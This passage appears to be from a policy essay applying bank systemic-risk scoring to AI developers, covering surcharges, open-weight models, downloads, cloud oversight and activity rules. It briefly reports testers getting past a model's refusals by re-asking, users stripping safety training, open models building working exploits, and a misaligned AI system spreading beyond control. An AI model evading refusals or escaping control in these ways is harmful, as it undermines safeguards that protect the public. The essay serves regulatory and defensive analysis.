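| Security of model weights | Against criminal groups | Against well-funded state attackers | Government security testers | $40 million |
| Cover for harm to others | $500 million | $1 billion | Insurance supervisors | $10 million |
| Practice switches by critical customers | One a year | Two a year | The customers' own regulators | $5 million |
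| Time during which only 10% of customers get a new model | Two weeks | Four weeks | Government examiners, using Cedar's logs | $72 million |

The total is $132 million, or about 9% of Cedar's $1.5 billion revenue. More than half comes from the slower releases, because Cedar loses 90% of $10 million a week for two more weeks, four times a year. Extra testing costs almost nothing by comparison. Developers would therefore probably lobby hardest against delays, and a regulator could encourage them to finish their tests and fix the problems early by shortening the delay for those that do.

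Under ARI's proposal, a permanent government team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervisors at the largest banks, would examine each developer's safety practices, while other teams tested its models. ARI doesn't think a healthy market for private examiners exists yet, so the government would do all the work at first. Later, private examiners would have to rotate, and none could earn more than a set share of its revenue from a single developer.

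If equity costs 6 percentage points more a year than the debt it replaces, a bank that needs another €2.5 billion of equity pays an extra €150 million a year. But the bank still has the €2.5 billion and can use it to absorb any loss, whereas Cedar has spent its money on particular precautions that may prove to be the wrong ones.

Cedar could return to the first bucket by cutting its substitutability score from 1,500 to below 1,200. For example, it might cover its hospital customers' cost of keeping a second model ready, so that they could switch within days. Cedar would save up to $132 million a year, and the surcharge would have worked as intended by making Cedar's failure less damaging.

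### Harm that no reserve can undo

The bank tools all depend on a bank's losses being in money. A euro of equity covers a loss from a bad loan or from fraud equally well, so supervisors needn't know in advance which will happen. Some AI harms are also financial, such as the income a shop loses during an outage. But money can't bring back people killed in an attack with a biological weapon, and a developer can't recall a model once thieves have copied it.

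Banks also have a lender of last resort. If frightened customers withdraw their money, the central bank can lend enough to keep a sound bank open. Mehta points out that nothing similar exists for a misaligned AI system that has begun to spread, so precautions taken beforehand matter more. For outages, a government could provide a partial substitute by reserving computing capacity for hospitals and payment companies to use when a developer's service fails.

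Mehta replies that regulators can keep the function of a bank rule without copying its form. This is convincing for preventing failures and for keeping critical services running, because neither depends on the harm being financial. It is less convincing for absorbing losses. Insurance and reserves can cover ordinary damage, but nothing can absorb irreversible harm, so regulators would have to rely entirely on preventing it.

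The strictest requirements for AI developers should work differently from the bank surcharge. The surcharge is in effect a price, since a bank may stay as large as it likes if it holds the extra capital. A developer shouldn't be able to buy the right to keep a very dangerous model behind weak security. For such models, the regulator should set conditions that the developer must meet before it continues, and no amount of insurance should make up for missing them.

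Even this assumes that someone knows which precautions are enough. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to *Who Can Say No?*. He also said that his company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If he is right, a score could still direct the most scrutiny to the developers that matter most, but a developer could meet every requirement in its bucket and be unsafe.

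### State backing and the advantage of being big

Putting a developer on an official list might suggest that the government will rescue it. Lenders would then charge it less interest, as they still seem to do with large banks, and customers might prefer it to a smaller rival.

Even without a list, governments would have the same motive to rescue a developer that runs half a country's hospitals, and investors could work that out. The list matters less than whether the government has an alternative to a rescue. If a bridge service can keep the hospitals running, the government can let the shareholders lose their money. A list with no plan for such a service would be the worst combination, because it would confirm the developer's importance and leave a rescue as the only option.

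AI developers could also benefit from a largely non-financial guarantee. A government that depends on a developer's model may be reluctant to switch it off, even when the model is dangerous. Backup models would also reduce this reluctance, which is another reason to require critical customers to practise switching to them.

The other worry is that the rules would protect the companies already at the top. Mehta calls this a compliance moat, since large laboratories can afford heavy requirements that smaller ones can't. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.5% of revenue from a developer with $10 billion in sales and 50% from one with $100 million.

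A scoring system avoids much of this problem by placing the burden on the developers with the highest scores. A small competitor below the cutoff would bear none of it, which would give it an advantage. But as it grew and neared the cutoff, it might turn customers away to avoid the first set of requirements, leaving the biggest developers with less competition. Phasing in the requirements as the score rises would help, as would letting several small developers share testing facilities.

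Mehta also suggests grants for academic and non-profit developers, free compliance software and supervised trials for start-ups. To keep large developers from shaping the rules in their favour, he would make officials wait before taking jobs at laboratories and disclose private meetings with those laboratories. A regulator should also tell hospitals and other public buyers that being on the list is not a sign of quality. If these buyers accepted only listed developers, smaller rivals would lose the customers they need to compete.

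## Can a score for firms follow risk into open weights and downstream products?

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision scores a parent bank and its subsidiaries as one consolidated group, so a bank can't lower its score by moving derivatives from its head office to a subsidiary abroad. The surcharge applies to the same group, although a country that hosts a subsidiary may also impose its own requirement there.

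A bank's score can track risk because every exposure sits on somebody's balance sheet. If a bank sells a €1 billion loan, the loan moves from its books to the buyer's, and both the bank's score and the damage its failure would do fall. But when an AI developer publishes a model's weights, it keeps the original while thousands of other people may hold identical copies, and no set of accounts records them all.

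The Committee has had to settle before which companies count as part of a banking group. The global rules for insurers didn't formally cover insurance companies owned by banks, and some countries counted those companies as part of the banking group while others left them out. In 2018 the Committee decided to count them for every group. It could do so because the insurers belonged to the groups and kept accounts, whereas someone who downloads a model has no such tie to its developer.

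### How far behind open models are

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor requests, block dangerous ones, ban users and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Users can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, often easily.

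The danger depends partly on how good the open models are. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index. For cybersecurity, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from that February. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from the previous November. The network had no defenders, so neither result shows how the model would do against a well-protected company.

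The gap may be wider than four months. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, argues that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity, dated October 2026. AISI warns that its figure doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April. Kimi K3, a later open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*.

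Even the longer estimates are short compared with the two years between the date of a bank's figures and the start of the higher surcharge based on them. If a regulator required strict safeguards for a closed model with a new ability to attack computer networks, an open model might offer much the same ability without those safeguards before the first yearly score came out.

### A small company with a powerful model

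Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. At that rate, it would pass the American state laws' $500 million threshold in 2028.

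Training compute may not identify Z.ai either. Epoch AI estimates that training GLM-4.7, the company's December 2025 model, took 4.4×10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the European threshold.

The number of tokens that Z.ai processes would not capture all use of GLM-5.2. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so none of that activity would appear in Z.ai's records. The same is true of anyone else who runs a copy.

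A developer's score can depend heavily on whether the regulator counts copies of its model that other people run. In one month, all the developers in a sample process 1,000 trillion tokens, including 2 trillion processed by Damson, another invented developer. Other people process a further 198 trillion tokens on copies of Damson's model. If the regulator counts only Damson's own servers, Damson scores 20 basis points for tokens. If the regulator adds the copies' tokens to both Damson's figure and the total, Damson scores 1,669 basis points (200 ÷ 1,198).

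Which score is more accurate depends on what goes wrong. If Damson goes bankrupt, everyone with a copy can carry on, so the low score is about right. AISI counts this among the benefits of open weights, because users get a model that its provider can't change or withdraw. If someone finds a flaw that lets attackers take over any agent built on the model, the high score is better, because Damson can publish a fix but can't install it on other people's machines. Neither score is much help in judging the risk of deliberate misuse, because one copy may be all that a skilled attacker needs.

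### Products built on a hosted model

AI risk also spreads from the developer through downstream deployers, the companies that build products on a model someone else developed. A developer that hosts the model can still see the requests and cut a customer off, but it may not know what the product does with the answers. One deployer might use a model to draft job advertisements, while another lets the same model approve drug orders in a hospital. The second product is more dangerous, mainly because of the permissions its deployer gave the model.

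A chain of companies also hides how many people depend on a model. Suppose a software company builds a records system on Cedar's model and sells it to 2,000 hospitals. Cedar's accounts would show one medium-sized customer, so an indicator that counts business customers weighted by size would miss nearly all the hospitals unless the software company reported them. The software company matters too, because the hospitals would lose their system if it went bankrupt, even if Cedar's model kept working.

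Some deployers can switch models very quickly. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open models, includes data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. The data cover the ten most used open models each month. Meta's share of the tokens those models processed fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, when none of its models were in the top ten. A model that the Chinese company Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27.2% by January 2026. OpenRouter's customers probably find switching unusually easy, and a hospital would take much longer.

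### Where the risk goes in finance

Bank rules also have a boundary problem, because strict rules can push lending to firms the rules don't cover. Investment funds, hedge funds and other nonbank financial institutions held $256.8 trillion in 2024, or 51% of the world's financial assets, according to the FSB. Their assets grew by 9.4% that year, twice the rate for banks.

Most of this is not business that moved out of banks. The total includes ordinary investment funds, and the FSB's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) also examines a narrower set of activities that are more likely to cause trouble. The 51% share was also close to its level before the pandemic. The FSB links the growth in 2024 to investors' appetite for risk and rising asset prices, which would have made these funds grow under almost any bank rules.

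There is better evidence from American home loans, where nonbanks' share of new lending nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) uses a model to attribute roughly 60% of that growth to the heavier regulation of banks and about 30% to nonbanks' better technology. The 60% covers the whole regulatory burden on American banks after the crisis, so it doesn't show that the G-SIB score drove lending away.

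Supervisors can still follow some of the business that leaves banks. A bank that lends to a private credit fund reports the loan under interconnectedness, and the fund is a legal entity that authorities can question. However, the FSB found severe gaps in the regulatory data on private credit. With open models, there may be no company to question. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of all downloads on its platform are of models from individuals or from scattered groups with no clear location.

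### Why insurers no longer have a similar list

The FSB also used to name global systemically important insurers, starting with nine in 2013. It suspended that list in 2020 and abandoned it in 2022. It now relies on the Holistic Framework of the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which monitors both large individual insurers and activities across the sector. In 2025, the FSB reaffirmed its decision to drop the list.

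The argument for watching activities is that many ordinary firms can together cause the same harm as one giant. Suppose 50 medium-sized insurers, none of them near the top of a ranking, sell savings policies that customers can cash in at short notice. If interest rates jump and customers rush to withdraw, all 50 may have to sell the same kinds of bonds in the same week.

Lists are still useful in insurance. The FSB publishes a list of insurers that must have resolution plans, because a plan for winding down a company has to be written for that company. The activity approach suits dangers that many firms share, such as those from copies of an open model.

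### Counting copies in the original developer's score

The simplest fix would be to count a model's downloads and derivatives (adapted versions) toward the score of the company that published it. Much of the data is already public, so a regulator could begin without asking developers for any. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) released the complete history of weekly Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025.

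Alibaba is far ahead by this measure. Lambert and Brand found that its Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about twice as many as Meta's Llama models, and accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February.

But the totals vary by source. In August 2026 Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face counted 151,448 in a report that Constellation Research quoted. Alibaba may have included derivatives on other platforms.

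Downloads are also a poor guide to danger. About three-quarters of those that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are cheap to run. Even among large models, the most downloaded are not the most capable:

| Model | Released | Downloads by May 2026 (million) | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 37.8 | 140.8 |
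| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 16.0 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 11.7 | 148.2 |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai), most downloaded version | February 2026 | 7.9 | 146.6 |

The older models have had more time to collect downloads, and the index can't reliably separate the last three. Still, a score based on downloads would rank OpenAI's model first by a wide margin, although it is the weakest of the four.

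Lambert and Brand correct for size and age with a relative measure:

relative adoption = the model's downloads ÷ the downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age

GLM-5 scored 20 on this measure after 30 days, meaning it had 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model. The measure stops tiny models from dominating, but it still tracks popularity.

Download and derivative counts are also easy to distort. Automated software tests may download the same model repeatedly, while a company that downloads it once and serves millions of people adds one to the total. Any request for the model's files counts as a download, so a rival could raise a developer's score by downloading its model many times. Hugging Face links a derivative to its original through a label on the derivative's page, so leaving the label off hides the connection.

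Timing is a bigger difficulty, because the developer can act on the risk only before it publishes the model. Afterwards, Hugging Face can delete the copies it hosts, but not those on private machines. A high score based on last year's downloads might make the developer more careful with its next model, but it wouldn't reduce the risk from the one already released.

The regulator should therefore assess an open model before release and assume that users will remove its safeguards. Even intact safeguards may not be much of an obstacle. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of CAISI's ten tasks that involved developing an exploit, a way to use a software flaw in an attack. A DeepSeek model occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

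Such a rule would have drawbacks. Open models let hospitals keep patient data on their own computers and outside researchers do safety work that requires access to the weights. Enforcement would also be uneven. Chinese models accounted for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, so a rule that bound only American and European developers would miss most of them.

### Scoring cloud companies and deployers

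Running a large model for many users takes a lot of chips, and many people rent them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies that rent out computing power keep records of their largest customers, check what those customers are doing and cut off those that break the rules. The companies already have billing records and basic data on hardware use, which Heim and colleagues think are probably enough to tell whether a customer is training or running a model and how much compute it uses. These data would not reveal what data went into training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

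Cloud companies can measure and stop large-scale use of an open model on their servers, which the model's developer can't do. They have no power over people who run it on their own machines. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Control through the cloud may not last much longer than that for a given capability.

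European regulators can already designate cloud companies as critical to finance under DORA. An AI regulator could go further and rank cloud companies and deployers as well as developers, but it should keep a separate list for each. A hospital may use a software company's product, which uses Cedar's model, which runs on a cloud company's servers. The hospital's system stops if any of the three fails, so each company's score should count the hospital in full. Splitting the hospital into thirds would understate the importance of all three companies. Counting it in full on a single list would include it three times in the total.

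There are far too many deployers for one regulator to score. Health and financial supervisors are better placed to find the important ones, because they can ask hospitals and banks which products are essential to their operations. The supervisors could then require a tested backup for those products.

### When a modifier takes on the developer's duties

Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The company's duties then cover the modification, and the original developer remains responsible for the rest.

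A third of Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-4.7 is about 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost $1.5 million at the price used earlier for the invented companies. A company that spends that much may well have added new abilities, and it is reasonable to hold it responsible for them. But the rule misses the change that matters most for misuse, removing a model's refusals, because that takes only a tiny fraction of this compute.

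The modifier knows how much compute it used, and a cloud company's records could confirm the figure. The AI Office could fine an established business that ignored its duties, but it would have trouble even finding an anonymous person who had uploaded a model. Hugging Face could do more in that case by testing the most popular derivatives and taking down those that combine a dangerous capability with missing safeguards, which would at least make them harder to find.

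This rule doesn't cover a company that builds a product on a hosted model without changing the model. The AI Act regulates the product instead, with duties that depend mainly on what the product is for. This suits the hospital example, where the danger came from letting the model approve drug orders.

### Rules for activities

A rule can also apply to an activity, whoever developed the model. A financial supervisor could require human approval whenever an AI agent pays out more than €10,000, whether the agent uses Cedar's service or a copy of GLM-5.2 on a bank's own servers. The supervisor could check compliance in the bank's payment logs. Suppose 40 firms each run 2.5% of the agents that make such payments, all using the same open model. Every firm would be well below a 15% cutoff, but the rule would still cover them all.

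Criminals will ignore rules like this, so the people they might attack have to act. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai can't take the model back, but Firefox's maker, Mozilla, can shorten the time between publishing a fix and sending it to users.

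AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and a regulator could use that lag to set deadlines. Hospitals and electricity companies would have four months to complete a set list of defences if tests showed that a high-scoring developer's closed model had a new ability to attack computer networks. During that time, the developer would have to give them supervised access to the model so that they could find their own weaknesses before anyone could use an open model to look for them.
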